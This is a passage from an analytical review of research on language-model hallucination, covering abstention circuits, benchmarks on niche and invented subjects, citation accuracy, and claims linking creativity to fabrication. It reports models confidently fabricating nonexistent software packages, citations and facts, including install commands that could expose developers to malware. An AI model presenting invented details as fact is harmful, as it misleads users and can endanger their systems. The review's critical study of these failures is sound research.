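Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components that matter by giving each candidate a gate that could turn its output down or off. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They also pushed all the gates open in one version of the procedure and closed in another. Components whose gates consistently resisted the push form the commit-abstain circuit, which contained 2.0% to 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

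Components are "commitment-promoting" if their gates stayed open when pushed to close, and "abstention-promoting" if their gates stayed closed when pushed to open. Nguyen and colleagues argue that commitment-promoting components in earlier layers make the model increasingly inclined to answer, and that abstention-promoting components correct this later, but often too weakly.

The layer-by-layer sums support this timing. Contributions favoured answering through about the first 80% of the layers, both on questions the model wrongly answered and on questions where it correctly abstained. Only after that point did contributions push sharply toward abstaining on the latter questions. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by ten nearly eliminated wrong abstentions, but multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by a thousand still left many wrong answers.

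However, the names of the two groups are misleading, because the gates respond to the *difference* between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions would be very useful for the task, so its gate would stay open and it would count as commitment-promoting. The paper's appendix also describes a hypothetical component that would count as abstention-promoting even though it favours answering on both kinds of question, because it does so more strongly on unanswerable ones.

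This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, models switched from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). This also lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, while removing the same number of random components from outside the circuit lowered it by 0.07. The study therefore gives good evidence that a small set of components carries much of the information about answerability, but weaker evidence that this set divides neatly into an early push to answer and a late correction.

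The early lean towards answering also seems to conflict with the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the conflict may not be real, because the studies used different models and methods, and the Claude examples were about named people. Fine-tuning could also make default refusal strong in one model and weak in another.

### Failure of knowledge or failure of control

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure". A model that fabricates a birthday lacks the correct date. The dispute is about whether it also lacks an internal signal that the date is missing, or has one that fails to prevent the fabrication.

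Ferrando and colleagues found some evidence that a model's internal activity can contain information about likely errors even on questions the model answers. They took questions that fine-tuned Gemma models had answered rather than refused, and looked for features that predicted errors before the answer began. The best feature in Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responded to statements about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

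But acting on a signal with an AUROC in this range would still produce many mistakes. Suppose the margins of answerable and unanswerable questions form two bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an AUROC of 0.811 gives $d\approx1.25$. A threshold halfway between the centres would misclassify $\Phi(-d/2)$, or about 27%, of each kind of question.

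The ten models actually erred on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions and 29% of answerable ones. By this rough calculation, that is about as many errors as a margin of that quality would produce with a well-placed threshold. The 27% alone is therefore not evidence that models fail to use a clear warning signal.

Another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives better evidence of a control failure. They trained a small network to predict answerability from the separate contributions of the circuit's components, before the model adds them together. On held-out questions, the network was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and its AUROC was 0.864, compared with 0.782 for the margin. A similar network that used random components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin on AUROC. The circuit's components therefore contain some useful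 information that is lost in the model's decision.

The network also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 points on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on, so it can't have learned only what unanswerable questions in its training benchmarks look like. But those two benchmarks, too, contain questions without definitive answers or with the relevant documents replaced, so they don't test whether the network can detect a missing fact about an obscure person.

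Models seem to fabricate rare facts at least partly because their internal signal of familiarity is too coarse. Features that activate on familiar names can distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Batkin, but they respond to the whole person rather than to a particular fact about him. A model may have learned Karpathy's field and employers but not which papers he wrote. Acting more firmly on name recognition wouldn't stop it from making up a paper, because that recognition switched off the refusal.

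The two failures call for different remedies. If a model has a good signal but its threshold for answering is too low, as it might be when grading rewards guesses, training could make it abstain more often. If the signal is poor, raising the threshold would reduce fabrication but also make the model refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

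## Benchmarks of current models on obscure and invented subjects

If a familiar name can stop a model from refusing to answer, models should fabricate more about subjects they half recognise than about subjects that don't exist. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a side experiment to a larger benchmark.

### Niche subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions in five domains. In geography, history and science, they asked about extremely obscure or invented facts, such as the official height of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar. In art and in research, they wrote 50 questions about real but niche items and 50 about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The niche items were works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*,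 a real work by Abir Karmakar, and which gallery represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian* by Aisha K. Belmonte, which is made up.

In both art and research, models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the niche ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that invented items have left no consistent traces in the training data, while niche ones have often left some. Those traces don't contain the answer, but they give a guess some chance of being right, which makes it worth trying.

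The idea of traces fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong guess at a paper by Andrej Karpathy. The chance of a lucky guess explains less, because some questions asked for a paper's DOI, a long identifier that a model is very unlikely to guess. It could explain answers to those questions only if models carried over a habit of guessing from easier ones.

Fan and colleagues also don't measure training coverage directly. They infer thin coverage from citation counts and the size of galleries, and they acknowledge that what counts as niche depends on a model's training data. A direct test would need an open model such as OLMo 2, whose training corpus anyone can search. Another possible explanation is that a model might reject invented names for their style. *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, for example, sounds rather like a title that a language model would make up.

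GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often when it reasoned before answering, especially on niche items. So without reasoning, it answered some questions even though it could have worked out that it should abstain, which looks more like a failure of control than of knowledge. DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often when they reasoned, so reasoning doesn't always increase abstention.

### Software that doesn't exist

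Models can be much less cautious about invented software. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 models with public weights. Some requests were mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Others were for packages, functions or protocols that don't exist. A judge model compared each response with a note on why the request was impossible. Its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses.

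The models wrote code with no basis in any real library or theorem for 54% of the requests and refused 31%. For the remaining 15% they gave an acceptable answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelt package name.

The 54% mixes two problems. Impossible algorithms aren't a matter of thin coverage, because textbooks explain why they are impossible. The requests for plausible but nonexistent software are closer to a question about an unfamiliar subject, and on these the 17 models averaged about 72%. The table shows how the rates changed with model size. (npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages.)

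| Model size | Impossible algorithms and requirements | Plausible nonexistent software | Nonexistent npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models did much better on the impossible algorithms but only somewhat better on the invented software. We would expect this from the distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts, since no rule determines whether somebody has published a Rust package called `serde_ultra`. Size isn't the only factor, because MiniMax-M3, with 428 billion parameters, fabricated answers to 31% of the requests for nonexistent software, while the larger DeepSeek-V3.2 did so for every request for an invented npm or Rust package.

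One such request was for help with the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite`, which has never existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options, a version in another language, and a tip about keeping passwords out of shared code. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. A developer who runs the install command could install malware, because attackers register names that models are likely to invent.

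These results seem to contradict the finding that models abstain on invented artworks. One difference is that `dotenv` is a real and very popular package, so part of the name `dotenv-vault-lite` appears often in the training data even though the package itself does not. Models also fabricated on 94% of requests for invented npm packages but only 33% of those for invented Java software. This may be because npm contains millions of packages with names made from common words, so an unfamiliar combination of such words is often a real package.

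The framing of a request also affects how often models fabricate. Dasu and colleagues put each request in one of ten settings. Models hallucinated 64% of the time when the user wanted an example for internal documentation, compared with 43 to 44% when the user was a learner or had a "quick question". Each request appeared in only one setting, but the settings ranked in the same order after an adjustment for request type. A prompt that takes the package's existence for granted makes fabrication more likely, and Ivgi and colleagues' questions about imaginary artists may have had the same effect.

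About 66% of the hallucinations were confident fabrications, meaning complete code with no warning. In another 19%, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, but wrote the code anyway. These cases are evidence of a control failure, since the model expressed the doubt in its answer. Answers with such warnings made up 4% of the hallucinations of the two oldest models and 29% of those of the three models that hallucinated least. These percentages are rough, because the judge's labels for the type of hallucination matched the human labels only 67% of the time.

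Dasu and colleagues also included 91 requests that can be satisfied, most of them nearly identical to an impossible one. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses to these. They could therefore probably refuse more often without turning down many valid requests, at least on well-known software. Controls that replaced an invented package with a real but obscure one would be a harder test.

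### Citations in long answers

The main part of *HalluHard* is closer to how people use chatbots for research. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, medicine and research, and 200 on coding. A second language model writes two follow-up questions, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources.

For law, medicine and research, Fan and colleagues sampled up to five claims from each answer. A judge model then searched for the cited source and read its full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source didn't exist as described or didn't support the claim. For coding, a whole response counted as hallucinated if it tried to install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

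| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

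All these models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Without reasoning, GPT-5 averaged 71.8%, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, averaged 58.8%.

On research questions without web search, 84.0% of Opus 4.5's claims failed under a strict judge that counted partial support as a failure. Fewer than half of those failures were due to a faulty reference (38.6% of all claims). In the rest, about 45% of all claims, the model cited a real source that doesn't fully support the claim. For example, one claim was that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it says that the answers shouldn't change over time. This error would do a reader less harm than an imaginary court case.

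Web search reduced faulty references to about 7% for both models. For Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims that misreported a real source, from about 45% to 23%. For GPT-5.2, that share was 47% without search and 46% with it. Neither model could open PDF files from the links it found, and GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, so it may have cited papers after seeing only a summary.

Allowing web search changes the task from recognising the limits of what the model learned in training to finding a document that can supply the missing fact and reporting it accurately. Fabrication rates measured with search better predict what users of search-enabled chatbots will see, but they are weak evidence of whether a model can recognise an unfamiliar subject.

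The rates without search also don't isolate the effect of thin coverage of a subject. One of the research questions is how survival analysis, a standard branch of statistics, handles incomplete observations. Textbooks cover this topic, but the training data contains little about which paper supports which sentence, and the instruction to cite requires the model to supply that information.

Hallucination rates in law, medicine and research also rose as conversations went on, and between 4% and 20% of a model's faulty references from the first turn reappeared later. Once a model fabricates a reference, it becomes part of the prompt for later turns, where it can look like evidence.

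The coding results allow a rough comparison by coverage, because far more public code is written in Python than in Elixir or Scala. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of responses about Python, 62% about Elixir and 63% about Scala. The rates for Opus 4.5 were closer together, at 20%, 23% and 29% respectively. Fan and colleagues see this as possible evidence that niche knowledge leads to hallucination. But one of their questions was a request for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking method, and a less popular language may not have that many. Part of the gap could come from requests for more items than exist.

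### What the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures

Short questions answered without tools are a cleaner test of what a model does when it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at the testing company Artificial Analysis, introduced a set of such questions. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores aren't comparable with those from the first version. A grading model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

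Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

Correct answers don't appear anywhere in this formula. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model *failed* to answer correctly, which makes it easy to misread. Here are two imaginary models on 100 questions:

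| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 20 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 16 |
| Not attempted | 2 | 64 |
| Hallucination rate | 8/10 = 80% | 16/80 = 20% |
| Net score (correct minus incorrect) | 82 | 4 |

Model A has four times the hallucination rate of Model B but gives half as many wrong answers. The published hallucination rate measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The share of given answers that are wrong is about 8% for A and 44% for B.

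Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting resembles Model A. It has the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1, at 79%, and the highest net score, at 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it didn't get right. Its hallucination rate is therefore roughly 57% (anywhere from 51% to 63%, because the published figures are rounded), which means it guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer.

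Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rates on version 1.1, both at 4%. Of every 25 questions they didn't answer correctly, they answered about one wrong and abstained or answered in part on the rest. This is strong evidence that a current model can avoid nearly all fabrication on short factual questions. However, the rate doesn't show how many correct answers a model gives up by abstaining, because it includes no penalty for abstention.

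A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would get 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even as its accuracy improves, as happened with two earlier Claude models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 67.2% accuracy on the first version, up from Fable 5's 65.4%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Fable 5.1 answered more questions, and its correct and wrong answers each rose by about two percentage points as shares of all questions, so the net score stayed level.

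Rates are also hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers a different set of questions. The questions that a very knowledgeable model misses may be ones where a tempting wrong answer is common on the web, while a weaker model's misses include many subjects it doesn't recognise at all. Outsiders also can't tell whether a model missed a question because its training data barely covered the subject or because the question is hard for some other reason.

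Overall reliability on this kind of question has improved a lot. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer a difficult question correctly, which gave them net scores below zero. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a version of the test that gives most models lower scores than the original did.

### Similar knowledge, different abstention

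The effect of guessing more readily is easiest to see in two models with apparently similar knowledge. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picked entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, while balancing common and uncommon types. It asked 25 models for a short overview of each entity, including three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. A first check sorted the responses into abstentions, responses that matched the entity's description, and responses about something else.

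Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B both matched the description 38.8% of the time. But Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and Gemma on only 2.5%, so Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. How large this difference looks depends on the denominator:

| Hallucinated responses as a share of | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 59% |
| Questions the model attempted | 44% | 60% |
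| Questions without a matching response (as in AA-Omniscience) | 49% | 96% |

Robertson and colleagues take the equal match rates to mean that the two models have equally broad knowledge. This holds only if Llama would have been wrong about every entity it declined to describe. If it could have described some of them correctly, its knowledge is broader than Gemma's, and abstention explains less of the gap. The check for matches is also approximate. It measures how similar a response is to the description, and it agreed with human judgments 79% of the time.

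GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each hallucinated on about 8% of the questions they attempted, but GPT-5 abstained on 10% of all questions and GPT-5-mini on 50%. A user would notice this difference at once, but a hallucination rate calculated over attempts does not show it.

A second check covered the three requested facts in responses that had matched the description. Large models had less of an advantage on these facts. Gemma 2 9B described the wrong thing in 60% of its attempts and GPT-5 in 8%, but their error rates on individual facts were 52% and 24%. GPT-5 usually described the right subject but got some details wrong. Robertson and colleagues counted missing facts as wrong, so part of the 24% is omission rather than fabrication.

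## Studies of new text that users value in zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Benchmarks that ask about invented subjects count any made-up detail as an error. But users often want made-up details, and a prompt can ask for them even about an invented word.

### Made-up words with and without definitions

Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could use invented words by giving it each word's definition and asking for a sentence containing the word. One prompt defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down very fast, and GPT-3 wrote about a game of tag in which the narrator's little sister "started doing these crazy farduddles". Another defined a "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, and GPT-3 wrote that the narrator had been given one by an uncle and loved to play it.

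The request for an example sentence allows the model to invent details such as the uncle, so he isn't a fabrication even though he doesn't exist. The only part of the sentence that has to be right is that people can play a Gigamuru, and the definition supports this.

Now suppose a user asks what a farduddle is and gives no definition. If the model replies that it is a kind of Scottish oatcake, that is a fabrication. If the user asks the model to make up a meaning, the same oatcake is an invention. The word is equally unfamiliar in all three cases:

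| Request | Support for the word's meaning | Permission to invent |
|---|---|---|
| Use "farduddle" in a sentence, given its definition | The definition in the prompt | Everything except the meaning |
| Explain what "farduddle" means | None | None |
| Make up a meaning for "farduddle" | None | The meaning too |

The evidence that GPT-3 could do the first task is encouraging but limited. It consists of five sentences that Brown and colleagues judged themselves, though they note that they didn't retry or leave out any prompts. The weakest sentence used "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which Brown and colleagues call awkward but plausible as a description of a toy sword fight.

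*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) gave the same prompts to two much smaller models. OPT 1.3B repeated the definition of "farduddle" instead of using the word, copied the worked example when asked about a vegetable called a "yalubalu", and wrote a sentence for "screeg" that did not fit. The similarly sized DeBERTa 1.5B mostly did better. OPT's copying resembles the behaviour of the small Pythia models that filled their lists with repetitions instead of enough new items.

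Some undefined words offer clues to their meaning. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of nonexistent terms and entities, blends "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then substitutes it for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". A reader can tell that this should be a branch of chemistry, but not what it studies.

*KoAGE* (2026), a study of new Korean words, found that clues to a word's meaning matter. Two-thirds of its institutional words are strings of nouns whose parts supply the meaning. Half of its colloquial words are blends and abbreviations, which omit parts of the original words. Models did worst on colloquial words, but the differences between subject areas disappeared when the task included a definition or an example of the word in use.

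However, a definition in the prompt doesn't always override what a model has already learned. When asked how a familiar-looking word was formed, models tended to keep their earlier analysis even when given the correct definition. "Farduddle" may have been easier for GPT-3 because it has no established meaning to conflict with the one in the prompt.

### What few-shot examples signal

The worked examples in a few-shot prompt show what an answer should look like, but they can also influence its content. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sample sentence in which travellers in Africa saw cute animals called whatpus, and asked it to write a sentence using "yalubalu", which they defined only as a vegetable that looks like a big pumpkin. GPT-3's sentence was also set on a trip to Africa.

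Examples in a prompt can also imply that every question has an answer. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker questioned the model using OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, whose five examples were all factual questions with correct answers. When he asked how to sporgle a morgle, GPT-3 answered "by using a sporgle". It also named Queen Elizabeth I as president of the United States in 1600. As with the lists of imaginary manga, the most likely continuation of such a document was an answer.

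In *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, Sabeti changed the prompt to tell GPT-3 to answer normal questions and respond to nonsense with "yo be real", and included examples of both. GPT-3 then flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. So it could distinguish much of the nonsense it had been answering from sensible questions, but needed a prompt that made an objection a likely continuation.

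GPT-3 also picked up unintended patterns from these examples. At first it rejected a question about how a hard drive works, apparently because both examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions to the examples fixed this. One nonsense example was about how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and GPT-3 then rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii.

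Davis (2022) suspected that prompts showing GPT-3 how to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real" teach it to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He added "I don't know" as a third option and asked sensible but odd questions. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that it did better than chance but wasn't reliable. A few examples can therefore make a model decline more often without teaching it very well when to do so.

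Finally, examples can show whether the model may make things up. The sentence about the whatpus is plainly made up, which signals that GPT-3 may invent things too. The examples in Lacker's prompt were all true, which signals that it shouldn't, but they also signal that it must always answer. When a question is unanswerable, the model can't give the true and specific answer that such a prompt calls for.

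Zero-shot prompts have no examples to provide these signals, so the model relies more on the wording of the request and the behavior it learned in fine-tuning. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports on BullshitBench, a benchmark of nonsense questions. Models accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time.

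The model-comparison site Arena reports that most models still gave detailed answers on the benchmark's 100-question second version. Extended reasoning made most model families outside Anthropic's worse at detecting nonsense. Arena plausibly infers from the large gap between companies that developers can train models to detect it. But every question is nonsense, so the test can't show whether a model that objects often would also object when a user wants a silly answer to a silly question.

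### Are creativity and hallucination the same ability?

Some researchers argue that a model can't have creativity without hallucination, because both come from the same source. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, give the clearest version of the argument:

1. A model that produced only text from its training data would never produce anything new.
2. To improvise, a model must therefore be able to produce text $x$ that is almost absent from the training distribution, so that $p_{\text{train}}(x)\approx 0$ but $p_\theta(x)>0$, where $p_\theta$ is the model's own distribution.
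3. People call such text original when it appears in fiction and a fabrication when it appears in a factual answer.

The argument's first two steps are correct, but they apply to far more than creativity and hallucination. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a letter they wrote this morning. A faithful summary almost certainly doesn't appear in the training data, but it is neither fabricated nor especially creative. Most correct sentences more than a few words long are new in this sense. Creativity and fabrication both require producing new text, but so does accurate summarising, so this shared requirement doesn't show that creativity and fabrication are the same ability.

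Because of softmax, the condition $p_\theta(x)>0$ also holds for every text, so it does not distinguish a model that almost never fabricates from one that fabricates constantly.

A fabrication can also consist of text copied from the training data. The sentence "She was born in Aberdeen in 1902" may well appear there in a biography of someone else, but it becomes a fabrication when the model uses it to answer a question about the lighthouse keeper. A model restricted to its training data could therefore still hallucinate, by answering a question with a sentence that is true of something else, although Mohsin and colleagues claim that such a model never would.

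They also express the trade-off as an equation,

$$\mathcal A+\alpha\,\mathcal C=\kappa$$

where $\mathcal A$ is accuracy, $\mathcal C$ is creativity, $\alpha$ is a positive weight, and $\kappa$ is the model's total capacity. If $\kappa$ is fixed, any gain in creativity must reduce accuracy. But they propose this equation as a framework and don't derive it, so the trade-off is an assumption. It also isn't obvious why it should hold. Giving a model a document with the right birthdays would make its answers about birthdays more accurate, and wouldn't obviously make its stories any duller.

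Mohsin and colleagues make a more useful point about random sampling, which they say is harmful when a model is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, and desirable when many continuations are equally good. This distinction is hard to reconcile with treating creativity and hallucination as one thing. They also claim that models can't distinguish the two cases, so a fixed temperature has to compromise between them. This claim is about current models and decoding methods, and experiments can test it.

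*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) argues, mostly by analogy, that a language model's errors might contain discoveries. It cites astronomers' early dismissal of Copernicus's sun-centred model as an error and Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. The analogies are weak because Copernicus supported his model with calculations, Fleming investigated the mould that had killed his bacteria, and neither presented a guess as an established fact.

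Jiang and colleagues define creative work as both novel and useful, and they want a "convergent" phase that selects the valuable outputs from a larger set of hallucinations. In one study in their survey, GPT-3 proposed some "surprisingly good" new uses for everyday objects but failed to discard the impractical ones, which suggests that generating and selecting are separate skills.

Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, read the earlier literature as showing that creativity and hallucination are "neither identical nor independent", so concluding that they are unrelated would also go too far. Whether they share mechanisms within a model is a separate question from whether the argument about unseen text works.

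### Evidence that hallucinations can be valuable

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confabulation* that people often fill gaps in their knowledge with stories, and that stories help them understand and communicate. If hallucinated text is more story-like than accurate text, it might have some of the same benefits.

They measured this with a classifier that was trained to recognise stories on Reddit and scores each text from 0 to 1. They applied it to three sets of dialogues in which earlier researchers had labelled responses as hallucinated or not.

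| Dataset | Who wrote the hallucinated responses | Average story score, hallucinated | Average story score, truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

The hallucinated responses scored higher for story-likeness in all three datasets. The difference was about half a standard deviation in two of them, but only about a tenth in the one where a language model wrote all the hallucinated responses. In that dataset, the 75th percentile score was slightly higher for the truthful responses. The results are therefore better evidence about how people embellish than about how language models do.

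Sui and colleagues also report that more story-like responses were more coherent. With over 65,000 responses, this result is statistically significant, but the link is tiny (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.004, where 0 means that the story score doesn't help to predict coherence). They acknowledge not testing whether readers benefit. They also cite psychological evidence that stories persuade people more effectively than structured arguments do, which is useful in a novel but could lead readers to believe a false medical claim.

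In *Valuable Hallucinations*, Chen and Wang (2025) define a valuable hallucination as a statement that isn't true now but could be made true. They put 450 questions to the model Qwen2.5, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that told it to explain its reasoning, state its confidence, cite relevant information and stick to the facts. They sorted the answers by hand.

| | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for reasoning and evidence |
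|---|---|---|
| Answers without hallucination | 326 | 349 |
| Valuable hallucinations | 8 | 8 |
| Other hallucinations | 116 | 93 |
| Valuable share of all hallucinations | 6.45% | 7.92% |

The share of valuable hallucinations in the last row rose only because the second prompt removed 23 unhelpful ones, though Chen and Wang present the rise as an improvement in usefulness. The number that the researchers found valuable stayed at eight. This is still mildly encouraging, but eight cases with subjective labels can't establish much. The model's stated confidence didn't help sort the answers, since its correlation with their quality was 0.009.

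Chen and Wang's main example is very close to asking for the meaning of "farduddle". They prompted another model, ChatGLM, to explain the use of "CCCC formulas", which don't exist. It generated an explanation that the letters typically stand for "Concentration, Composition, Cross-Interaction, and Curvature", and that well-known equations in chemical engineering incorporate CCCC principles. Chen and Wang consider this explanation valuable because it is consistent and might inspire research.

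The idea might be inspiring, but it would be just as inspiring if the model had said that it didn't recognise the term and offered the four Cs as a suggestion. That would also spare a chemist from searching for formulas that nobody has written. Another of their examples, a design for a building that doesn't yet exist, is an ordinary invention because a design doesn't imply that the building is already there. Their definition is based on whether something is real and whether it could be, but not on whether the model presented it as fact, so it puts the building and the formulas in the same category.

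### Scoring novelty and quality together

A string of random letters is novel, so measuring the value of new text requires measuring its quality as well as its novelty. In an early attempt, *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues compared text from GPT-2 and three smaller models with the models' training data. The generated text was less novel than human writing over short stretches but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. Still, the models sometimes copied passages of more than a thousand words.

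GPT-2 also coined words, many of which suited their context. It used "painter-scientist" for someone who drew on both nature and art, and "re-nitrification" for a process that provides a new supply of nitrogen. Like human writers, it was more likely to put new words in quotation marks than existing ones, which helps show readers that the words are unusual. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2's new text was usually grammatical but fairly often had problems of meaning, such as self-contradiction. New text was therefore most reliable where the model could follow a learned pattern, such as how English builds compounds.

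Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, combined the two measures into one score. If $o$ is the share of short word sequences in a text that never appear in the training data, and $q$ is a rating of the text's quality, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{novelty score}=\frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are reasonably high. A text with $o=0.9$ and $q=0.1$ scores only 0.18, while one with 0.5 for both scores 0.5. (This "novelty" includes quality, unlike the plain property of being absent from the training data.)

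Padmakumar and colleagues applied the score to stories, poems and creative uses of tools from three families of open models whose training data they could search. Larger models and models trained further after pretraining scored higher, mainly because their output was better rather than more original. Changing the prompt, such as by adding unusual worked examples, had a much smaller effect and often raised originality but lowered quality.

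The score measures originality by wording, so an old plot in new words can score well. It can also miss fabrication, because a biography full of false details can score well if the quality rating covers style and not facts.

### Research ideas before and after testing

Users who ask for research ideas want something new, but an idea is valuable only if it has a decent chance of working. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked experts in language processing to rate ideas without knowing whether they came from a language model or other experts. On a ten-point scale, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. Reviewers considered the model's ideas slightly less feasible than the experts'.

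In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers tested how the ideas fared in practice. They randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than a hundred hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. New reviewers rated these papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. This closed the earlier gap, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

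The study shows that people who read only a proposal can overrate it, much as they can overrate a fluent factual answer. Even reviewers' judgments of novelty changed once they saw the finished work, so first impressions are a weak measure of whether a research idea is both new and valuable. The model's ideas still weren't fabrications, because a proposal doesn't claim that the experiment has succeeded.

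These studies used a model from 2024. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A model can therefore have few useful new ideas and still be quite able to fabricate text, which suggests that these are separate abilities.

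### New proofs with an external check

Mathematics allows a much stricter test, because a computer can check a proof. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026. This conjecture had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, they are

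$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc,\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc$$

For larger grids, the determinant and the permanent both add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. The determinant can be calculated quickly. The new proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the permanent has no comparable method, because no fixed power of the grid's size limits the number of additions and multiplications it needs.

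Aaronson notes that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks whether each step follows from axioms and earlier steps. The conjecture had been open for more than 40 years, so the models had no published proof to copy. Their proofs are still supported, because each step follows from established mathematics.

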